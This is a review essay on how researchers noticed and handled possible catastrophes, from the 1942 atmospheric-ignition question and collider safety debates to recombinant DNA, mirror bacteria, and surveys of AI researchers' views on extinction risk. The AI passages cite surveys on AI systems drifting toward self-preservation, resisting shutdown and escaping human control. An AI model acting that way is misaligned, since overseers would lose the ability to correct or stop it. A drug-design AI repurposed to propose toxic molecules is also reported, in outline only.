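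The physicists raised the question at a very good time. Los Alamos did not exist yet, and by Ord's figures the United States had spent about $15 million on the bomb, less than 1% of the eventual cost. Stopping would have cost little money, though the scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. They did some additional calculations, which reassured them, so they changed nothing else.

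The best-known version of the argument is a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946. By then the United States had exploded five bombs, two of them over Japan, so the report cannot be the check that cleared the first test, although the reasoning was probably similar. A patch of very hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions and loses it when fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if the patch gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore calculated a safety factor at each temperature, the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. A factor above 1 meant that the reaction would die out.

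Because they knew little about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. One version of the calculation assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. Even then, more energy would be lost than produced at every temperature, though the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the sun. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, about the size of a large house. The reaction would then stop anyway, because electrons would lose further energy by colliding with light, an effect whose discovery had won Compton a Nobel Prize.

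The physicists concluded, however, that they could not exclude a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They noted that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

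Later work supported their main conclusion. In a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe checked it separately by comparing a bomb with the stars. Nuclear reactions would be less frequent around a bomb than inside stars, and even in the sun, hydrogen and carbon react so slowly that using up the carbon would take millions of years. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as real seawater contains.

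An insider raised the danger early, a leading expert checked it within days, and the head of the group took it to his superior. Ord credits the scientists for this but criticises the conditions in which they worked. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and people who badly wanted the bomb had a motive to find it safe. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and asked a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch. Both would have been possible inside a secret project. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everybody else that the checking was good enough.

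Some physicists had related doubts at the time. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that a fusion bomb could not ignite the air, but that the first fission bomb test had been riskier because the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a slight risk of this kind would look very weak to an outsider. Bridgman mostly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how casually physicists had treated the question.

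### The disputed "three in a million"

The risk figure in many accounts of the ignition scare comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth of that and presumably a slip.

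Bethe rejected the number for decades. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, takes the threshold more seriously. He infers that Compton probably did say something of the kind, because Compton apparently never corrected the article even though it made him look willing to gamble with all of humanity. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton must have made it up and that it was far too large.

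Buck's article claims both that someone calculated a risk of just under three in a million and that Compton had a threshold of three in a million. It is very unlikely that anyone made such a calculation, because the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Compton may still have had the threshold in mind. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent points out that nobody seems to have objected in 1959. He estimates that to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, a risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if future lives count for nothing.

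### Why a tiny calculated risk may be too low

Suppose that a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should simply adopt that figure, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that ¬A means that it is flawed. The overall probability is then:

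P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to estimate the other terms themselves. The table shows how much those estimates affect the result when the report's figure is one in a billion. The second row is an example from Ord and his co-authors, and the other rows apply the same formula.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
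|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

In the second row, allowing for a possible mistake makes the estimated risk a thousand times larger. The same adjustment hardly matters for ordinary risks. It would raise an estimated 10% chance of an accident by far less than one percentage point.

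A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics papers may be more reliable, but a long argument can go wrong in many places.

A scientific calculation can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, 20 to 40 million years, failed because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The most relevant example is Castle Bravo, an American fusion bomb test in 1954. The designers expected about 5 megatons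 and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient of the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The 1946 calculation was better protected against error than its safety factor of 1.6 suggests, although a threefold error in the energy released, like the one at Castle Bravo, would have exceeded that factor. The physicists had assumed that nitrogen nuclei react with each other about 16 times as readily as measurements showed them reacting with neutrons, and no planned bomb could produce the temperature at which the margin was narrowest. Bethe's comparison with the stars did not depend on the same calculation. The fourth row of the table is therefore probably a better guide to atmospheric ignition than the second. Even if the report had contained a mistake, the atmosphere would very probably not have burned.

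One objection is that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the danger. This is true in general, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true figure cannot be much lower, and nearly any error will mean that it is higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. They also apply the formula to their own work. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take such reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million.

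### Particle colliders

The problem arose again in physics in 1999, when members of the public began to worry that a collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The alarm came from outside, and the machine was almost finished, so the physicists who assessed the danger had little room to recommend anything except going ahead.

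The groups that assessed the collider's safety relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the second statement did not follow, because fifty million ten-year runs, each with a risk of 2 in 100 million, would give one expected catastrophe. Another group wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk still left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent understands that the government had by then approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

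In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a deeper flaw that the physicists had not noticed. The Earth's survival cannot by itself show that such collisions are safe, because even in a universe where planets were often destroyed, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. This supported the physicists' conclusion that the collisions were safe, but the collider had already been running for five years on the basis of a faulty argument.

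Physicists handled the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, rather better. They gave a sequence of arguments that it would not create a dangerous black hole. Tiny black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that was wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. An error in one argument would not invalidate the others. Ord and his co-authors thought this a real improvement but wanted more work. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety case was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

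Kent proposed that society agree on an acceptable level of risk before it has to decide about any particular machine, and that experts with no stake in the experiment help study its dangers well before the experiment begins. Acting this early would also make it easier to reject an experiment, since physicists who have spent years building a collider will naturally hope to find it safe.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

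In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of Berg's students described the plan to Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher outside the laboratory, who telephoned Berg to object. The call led Berg to postpone the experiment, a small, clear case of midstream modulation.

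The worry soon spread to the whole field of recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. After hearing new results at a 1973 conference, participants wrote to the American national academies to ask for a study of the hazards. In 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and Berg later said they had no evidence of safety either. Sundaram writes that researchers kept to the moratorium "as far as it is possible to know", even though it delayed some worthwhile work.

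The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. After three days, the participants agreed that experiments with higher estimated risks should require more secure laboratories. They also recommended using safer host organisms and DNA carriers, and postponing some experiments, including those using DNA from dangerous pathogens. These recommendations became the basis of regulation in the United States and much of the world.

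Hardly anyone at Asilomar came from outside the field. *Responsible Anticipation*, published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, lists 153 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Sundaram adds that there was one bioethicist. The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and with gene therapy the question of whether people should alter human genes at all. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they had defined the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution. Critics have also wondered whether the scientists were mainly trying to head off stricter rules from outside.

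The omission of warfare was more serious for existential risk, since the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons. The hazards discussed turned out smaller than many had feared, so the meeting probably did not prevent a disaster. It did show that scientists in a promising field will sometimes stop work for months because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated. The sacrifice was fairly small, however, because the field was young, few companies had invested in it, and most researchers could expect to resume their experiments under the new rules.

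### Two viruses that alarmed outsiders

In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin finished experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Each group had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The US National Institutes of Health had partly funded the work. The researchers wanted to find out whether the virus could start a pandemic, and to help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in the wild virus.

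The dispute began after the researchers had their results. In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out key details. The next month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. People could still argue about publication and future experiments, but the researchers had already made the viruses.

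A smaller dispute followed when David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta made a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. They reported the work to a World Health Organization committee in 2016 and published it in 2018. Horsepox does not threaten people, and the team hoped to use it for a better vaccine. But it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and most younger people have no protection against it. Evans had expected this objection. He said the work was partly meant to prove that such a virus could be made, so that governments would stop assuming otherwise.

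Neither case fits the definition of a shock very well. The flu researchers set out to learn whether the virus could become more transmissible and worked in high-security laboratories, and Evans understood the connection with smallpox. Officials and the public were more surprised, and they learned of the experiments too late to influence them. The researchers might have run the same experiments even after more reflection, because they disagreed with their critics about the value of the work. To change the experiments, outside reviewers would have needed to see the proposals.

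### Drug designers and a conference invitation

A clearer example of a shock comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposed molecules and scored them, and the scientists used toxicity predictions to weed out the harmful ones. Then a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might be misused. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, admitted that they had never thought about such misuse before. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and dangerous chemicals, but had assumed these did not apply to people who worked on computers.

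To prepare their talk, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic. The scientists did not make any of them. The predictions may be wrong, and someone who wanted to use such a molecule would still have to produce it. Chemical weapons are also very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, so the case matters for how the scientists came to notice the danger.

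The company's researchers had worked with computer models of toxicity for years, including on projects about neurotoxins, before a single invitation led them to make the connection to weapons. Afterwards they kept the dangerous results to themselves and proposed restricting access to such software, setting up a hotline for reporting misuse, and training science students better in ethics. If someone had raised the possibility of misuse when the company was designing its software, it could have built in restrictions from the start. But the exercise also created an information hazard, because it left the company with a new list of possible weapons.

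One company's admission cannot show how often researchers overlook the risks of their work, because scientists who ignore a similar invitation do not usually write a paper about it.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of such molecules. Nobody has created one, but some biologists used to consider it an exciting long-term goal.

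In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning against creating mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise many microbes by their shape and might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it escaped and found enough to eat, it could infect people, animals and plants around the world, and nobody could retrieve it. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms until their own analysis changed their minds. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that one of the lead authors, Kate Adamala, had been among four principal investigators on a large US National Science Foundation grant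 for mirror-cell research.

They noticed the danger early, when they estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. At that stage, scientists could still abandon the goal without giving up much else, since most of the medical benefits would come from mirror molecules rather than living cells. Adamala and other pioneers stopped working towards mirror organisms. The case therefore comes close to what supporters of anticipatory reflection hope for.

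Institutions have responded more slowly. Since the warning, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has organised meetings in Manchester, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and at the National University of Singapore. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, dates the Singapore meeting to 28 September 2026 and says that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned of possible catastrophe that year. British government advisers were less certain, because a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system but have trouble infecting ordinary cells. *The Economist* was still urging countries in 2026 to agree not to fund mirror organisms, which suggests there was no general agreement. In July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy response and that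 few people outside specialist circles had heard of the subject.

The title of Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everybody in the field shares this view. Yet Ireland finds that preventing mirror life is harder than this agreement suggests. Some of the tools that would help to make mirror drugs could also bring a mirror cell closer, so scientists have to decide where to stop, and a ban would have to separate useful chemistry from steps towards a living cell.

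The *Mint* column attributes the success of the pause to five conditions: researchers in the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the work, the community was small, no state was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. The writer believes that the pause would have failed if any one of these had been missing. A single case cannot establish that, but the list is a useful guide to when scientists are likely to act on a warning. Only a few groups were working on fission in 1939, but one of them refused to withhold its results, and governments soon began to compete. The flu researchers did not agree that the danger outweighed the benefit.

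The pause on mirror-cell research has also been easy to keep so far. A scientist who gives up a goal that is ten years away loses a research direction but keeps the laboratory, the staff and most of the techniques. The pause will be harder to keep if mirror cells begin to look achievable and somebody sees commercial or military value in them. A secret project could already exist without the knowledge of the scientists who signed the warning.

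### What selected cases can show

These cases are a poor sample because they became famous through somebody writing them down, usually after an argument. Ord similarly warns that the people who seem most influential in the history of the atomic bomb seem so partly because their actions were easiest to observe.

The sample leaves out successes. If 100 research groups noticed a serious danger and 90 of them quietly dropped the experiment, historians might hear only about the ten that went ahead and caused a scandal, and wrongly conclude that researchers ignore warnings. Berg's postponed experiment is on record mainly because it led to Asilomar.

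The historical record also leaves out failures. A group that never thinks about a danger has nothing to report, and if no harm follows, nobody else has a reason to look into it. The drug designers would have been such a group if the Swiss laboratory had invited somebody else. The worst failures are missing because people can study only histories that left survivors, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in the collider debate. So the fact that no experiment has ended the world is weaker evidence of scientists' good judgement than it seems.

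Nobody knows which group of missing cases is larger, so counting the famous ones cannot show how often researchers notice dangers or act on them. The famous cases do show that researchers can do both. Three years before there was an atomic bomb to test, Teller asked whether one could ignite the atmosphere, and Adamala and her colleagues gave up a goal they had pursued for years. Finding out whether such people are unusual would require questioning researchers whose work has never made the news.

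## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' awareness

A researcher can hear about a possible catastrophe without believing in it, or believe in it without connecting it with their own work. The North Carolina drug designers, for example, knew of such worries but did not connect them with their software. One kind of awareness is therefore weak evidence of the others. Most of the evidence about researchers' awareness comes from artificial intelligence, where thousands of researchers have answered questionnaires. The evidence from the life sciences comes mainly from seminars and a small number of interviews.

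### Whether researchers have heard of the risk

From about 2004, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, two British specialists in biological weapons policy, ran seminars on dual-use research for life scientists, first in Britain and later in more than a dozen other countries. Few participants knew much about the debate over dual-use research or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and few thought work in their own field added to the threat. The first seminars came years before the disputes over the flu and horsepox viruses, so life scientists today have probably heard more about the subject.

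Nearly all AI researchers must have heard the claim that AI might cause human extinction, because many of the field's best-known scientists signed a public statement about it in May 2023. The arguments behind the claim are less familiar. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and, for comparison, several from ordinary machine learning.

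| Concept | Rough meaning | Share who had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
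| Empirical risk minimisation | A standard principle of machine learning: choose the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |

Field's abstract reports that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed with much the same idea, that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI.

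The people who knew least about these concepts tended to be the least worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This is possible, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and roughly a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everybody else. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

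### How likely AI researchers think extinction is

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers took part, 17% of those invited. In October 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but the 2023 results are the latest published.

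Each respondent in 2023 received one of three questions, chosen at random. The broadest asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked about the same outcome within 100 years, and the median answer to both was 5%. The third asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI and this causing the outcome. Its median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. The wording must therefore have affected the answers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

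Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 48% a year earlier. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

These figures cover several outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for permanent disempowerment or other disasters. Permanent disempowerment would still be an existential risk under Bostrom's definition, but not under the American law.

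The estimates may also be unreliable. Grace and her co-authors cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the chances of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. AI Impacts doubts that this affected its own results much, because somebody who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out that many respondents had no settled estimate before being asked.

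### Why only 3% named extinction as their main worry

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The team sees the result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

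| | Autumn 2023: probability of extinction | Summer 2024: main worry |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues | 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints |
| Share who reached the end | About 14% | About 5% |
| Payment | About $50 | None |
| Form of answer | A percentage | A free-text reply, which the team sorted into categories |
| Headline result | A median of 5% or 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

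The two headlines are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still write "fake news" as the main worry. The 2023 respondents ranked dangers in a similar order. When Grace and her colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern.

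The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%. Adding this category and those for advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment would raise the total to at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". But the broader total should not replace the 3.4%, since some of the added answers were probably about ordinary failures of control.

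Some respondents who named another worry had clearly heard of extinction risk and rejected it. One wrote that they were concerned about how people would use "stupid" AI for their own benefit, and that a rogue superintelligence did not worry them at all. Respondents were more likely to name existential risk or alignment if they agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. Just over half agreed, and about 5% of them named one of these concerns, compared with 1% of those who did not agree.

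The different questions don't fully explain these answers. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so we might expect anyone who took that estimate at face value to name extinction as their main worry. Perhaps respondents thought of extinction as distant. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, whereas misinformation was already in the news. Or they may have given a percentage because the form required one, without it much affecting what they thought about from day to day.

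The open question is probably the better guide to anticipatory reflection, because a researcher planning an experiment would usually have to think of the risk of human extinction without a questionnaire to prompt them.

### How opinion has changed since 2024

AI has advanced a great deal since these researchers answered in 2023. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that by September 2026 AI was already solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Researchers whose answers assumed slower progress would probably answer differently now.

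Newer evidence comes from much smaller groups. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems would improve their successors, which would then make further improvements even faster. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. These answers are unusually relevant to awareness because the interviewees were describing a danger that their own profession's normal work might create.

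In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

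These results suggest that concern is growing but don't show by how much. "Major risk" is vaguer than "extinction", and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Repeating the 2023 questions with the same kind of sample would be a stronger test.

### Interviews about catastrophic risk in AI and biotechnology

Questionnaires are a poor way to find out how researchers think about danger in their own work. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists for 30 to 80 minutes each. They found participants through contacts and recommendations, then looked for people who would make the group more varied. About half the participants worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Four-fifths were in the United States and the rest in the European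 Union, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams submitted the article in January 2021, so the remarks about AI predate the chatbots that made AI widely known.

The interviews had four main themes. One was the "engineering mindset", a strong interest in understanding physical phenomena and building things, which can crowd out interest in policy. A senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about governance at all because he found it "boring and distressing". An epidemiologist accepted that governance was necessary but thought it was for people with a passion for it. Neither denied that research could be dangerous, but both treated attention to the danger as a personal preference, like a taste for teaching or committee work.

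On the theme of self-government, interviewees thought that outsiders lacked the knowledge to regulate new work without researchers' help, though one warned that self-regulation could put foxes in charge of the chicken coop. Several praised a consortium of companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences, although it was largely voluntary and covered only about 80% of orders. Opponents had argued to one of its founders that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox DNA to a customer who then released the virus. Another interviewee thought biologists had drawn the wrong lesson from Asilomar, concluding that there had been nothing to worry about because recombinant DNA turned out to be quite safe.

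Interviewees mostly explained researchers' behaviour in terms of incentives. They said that technical work pays better than policy work, so people who could do either tend to choose the technical job. They also said that DNA suppliers have a selfish reason to be careful, because a company that supplied the DNA for a deadly epidemic would be ruined. Interviewees criticised commercial incentives more readily than academic ones. When Nathan and Hyams pressed a senior academic who also worked in industry about how to make AI safer at an early stage, he hesitated and then suggested regulating the big technology companies, not changing how universities reward research.

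The last theme, norms and persuasion, covers influences other than self-interest. Interviewees mentioned disasters that suddenly change opinion, and fashions that make some topics more attractive than others. One wanted research on predicting what a DNA sequence might do, which would help with screening, but said funders preferred "sexier" work. A few said that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, kept researchers interested in governance. In synthetic biology, the horsepox paper had made many people think about what they should publish.

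### Worrying about the laboratory next door

Many interviewees described their colleagues as indifferent to governance and themselves as exceptions. They discussed possible policies in detail, but often for a neighboring field. For example, a researcher used to safeguards on DNA synthesis was "amazed" that designers of new proteins had nothing similar. A computer scientist said that people building AGI knew somebody would have to control it, but "they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job".

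Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment". The people working on a technology at an early stage have the most power to change it, but tend to disregard that power. Researchers in neighbouring fields worry about the danger but have little influence. In the example of the virus group, the virologists would concentrate on making the method work while a protein chemist worried about its dangers. The chemist might in turn overlook a danger in their own proteins.

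This adds a problem to the original Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough early on. Somebody may know enough but work in a different laboratory. An easy remedy may be to ask researchers from neighbouring fields to look at a project while its design is still open. Robert Pollack played this role when he telephoned Paul Berg in 1971.

Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations for why so many interviewees saw themselves as exceptions, but do not choose between them. Scientists may care more about these questions than they admit to each other, so that each wrongly feels alone. Or most scientists may really be indifferent, and the interviewees may have been unusual because they had agreed to discuss catastrophic risk.

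The larger surveys of AI researchers give some support to the idea of hidden concern. In Grace and her colleagues' 2023 survey, 70% of the researchers who answered the question said society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. If many colleagues share a worry that each keeps private, showing them the results of an anonymous poll of their group might get them talking. There is no comparable evidence here for biotechnology.

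Nathan and Hyams write that responsible research and innovation (RRI) does not cover global catastrophic risk, which institutions tend to treat as a security matter if they consider it at all. They add that their interviewees did not mention RRI when they talked about changing research culture. Interviews with fifteen people cannot show what RRI programmes around the world contain, but the claim is consistent with the British funders' guidance, which is broad enough to cover catastrophic risk but does not mention it. Nathan and Hyams recommend adding catastrophic risk to rules that funders already enforce, which would reach researchers who regard the subject as optional.

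### Whether concern extends to their own projects

For a 2023 paper, Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers about unintended consequences of their work. Most thought it was important to consider such consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of an established method and the pressure to publish quickly. The interviews concerned ordinary social harms. The same obstacles probably apply more strongly to extinction, because researchers can learn from past examples of biased algorithms or privacy breaches but have no past case of human extinction to study.

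In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Agreement with the first statement may not mean that respondents accept a professional duty. The statement is easy to agree with because it is about researchers in general and doesn't commit anyone to changing a particular project.

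Grace and her colleagues found a similar gap in 2023. They described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. This could be a sensible judgement about timing, if they expected the problem to become easier to study later, or a way to put off an awkward subject.

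Nearly a quarter of the answers in the UCL results were about dangers from what other people might do with AI outside the laboratory, such as misusing it or relying on it too much. Yet two-thirds of respondents thought developers should be responsible for what their AI systems do once in use. O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised by how many accepted this, because technologists have often passed responsibility to users.

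Researchers who understand a danger in their own work may still do little differently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake. At Anthropic, by this account, people understood the stakes well but were caught in a race to be first. This is one former employee's impression, formed during a public dispute, but it describes two different problems. Better information might help people who have not thought about the danger, but would do little for those who understand it and feel unable to slow down.

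### Who answers, and what they leave out

People who care about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. If 20% of researchers worried about extinction, and they accepted survey invitations twice as often as other researchers, they would make up a third of the respondents and the survey would overstate concern.

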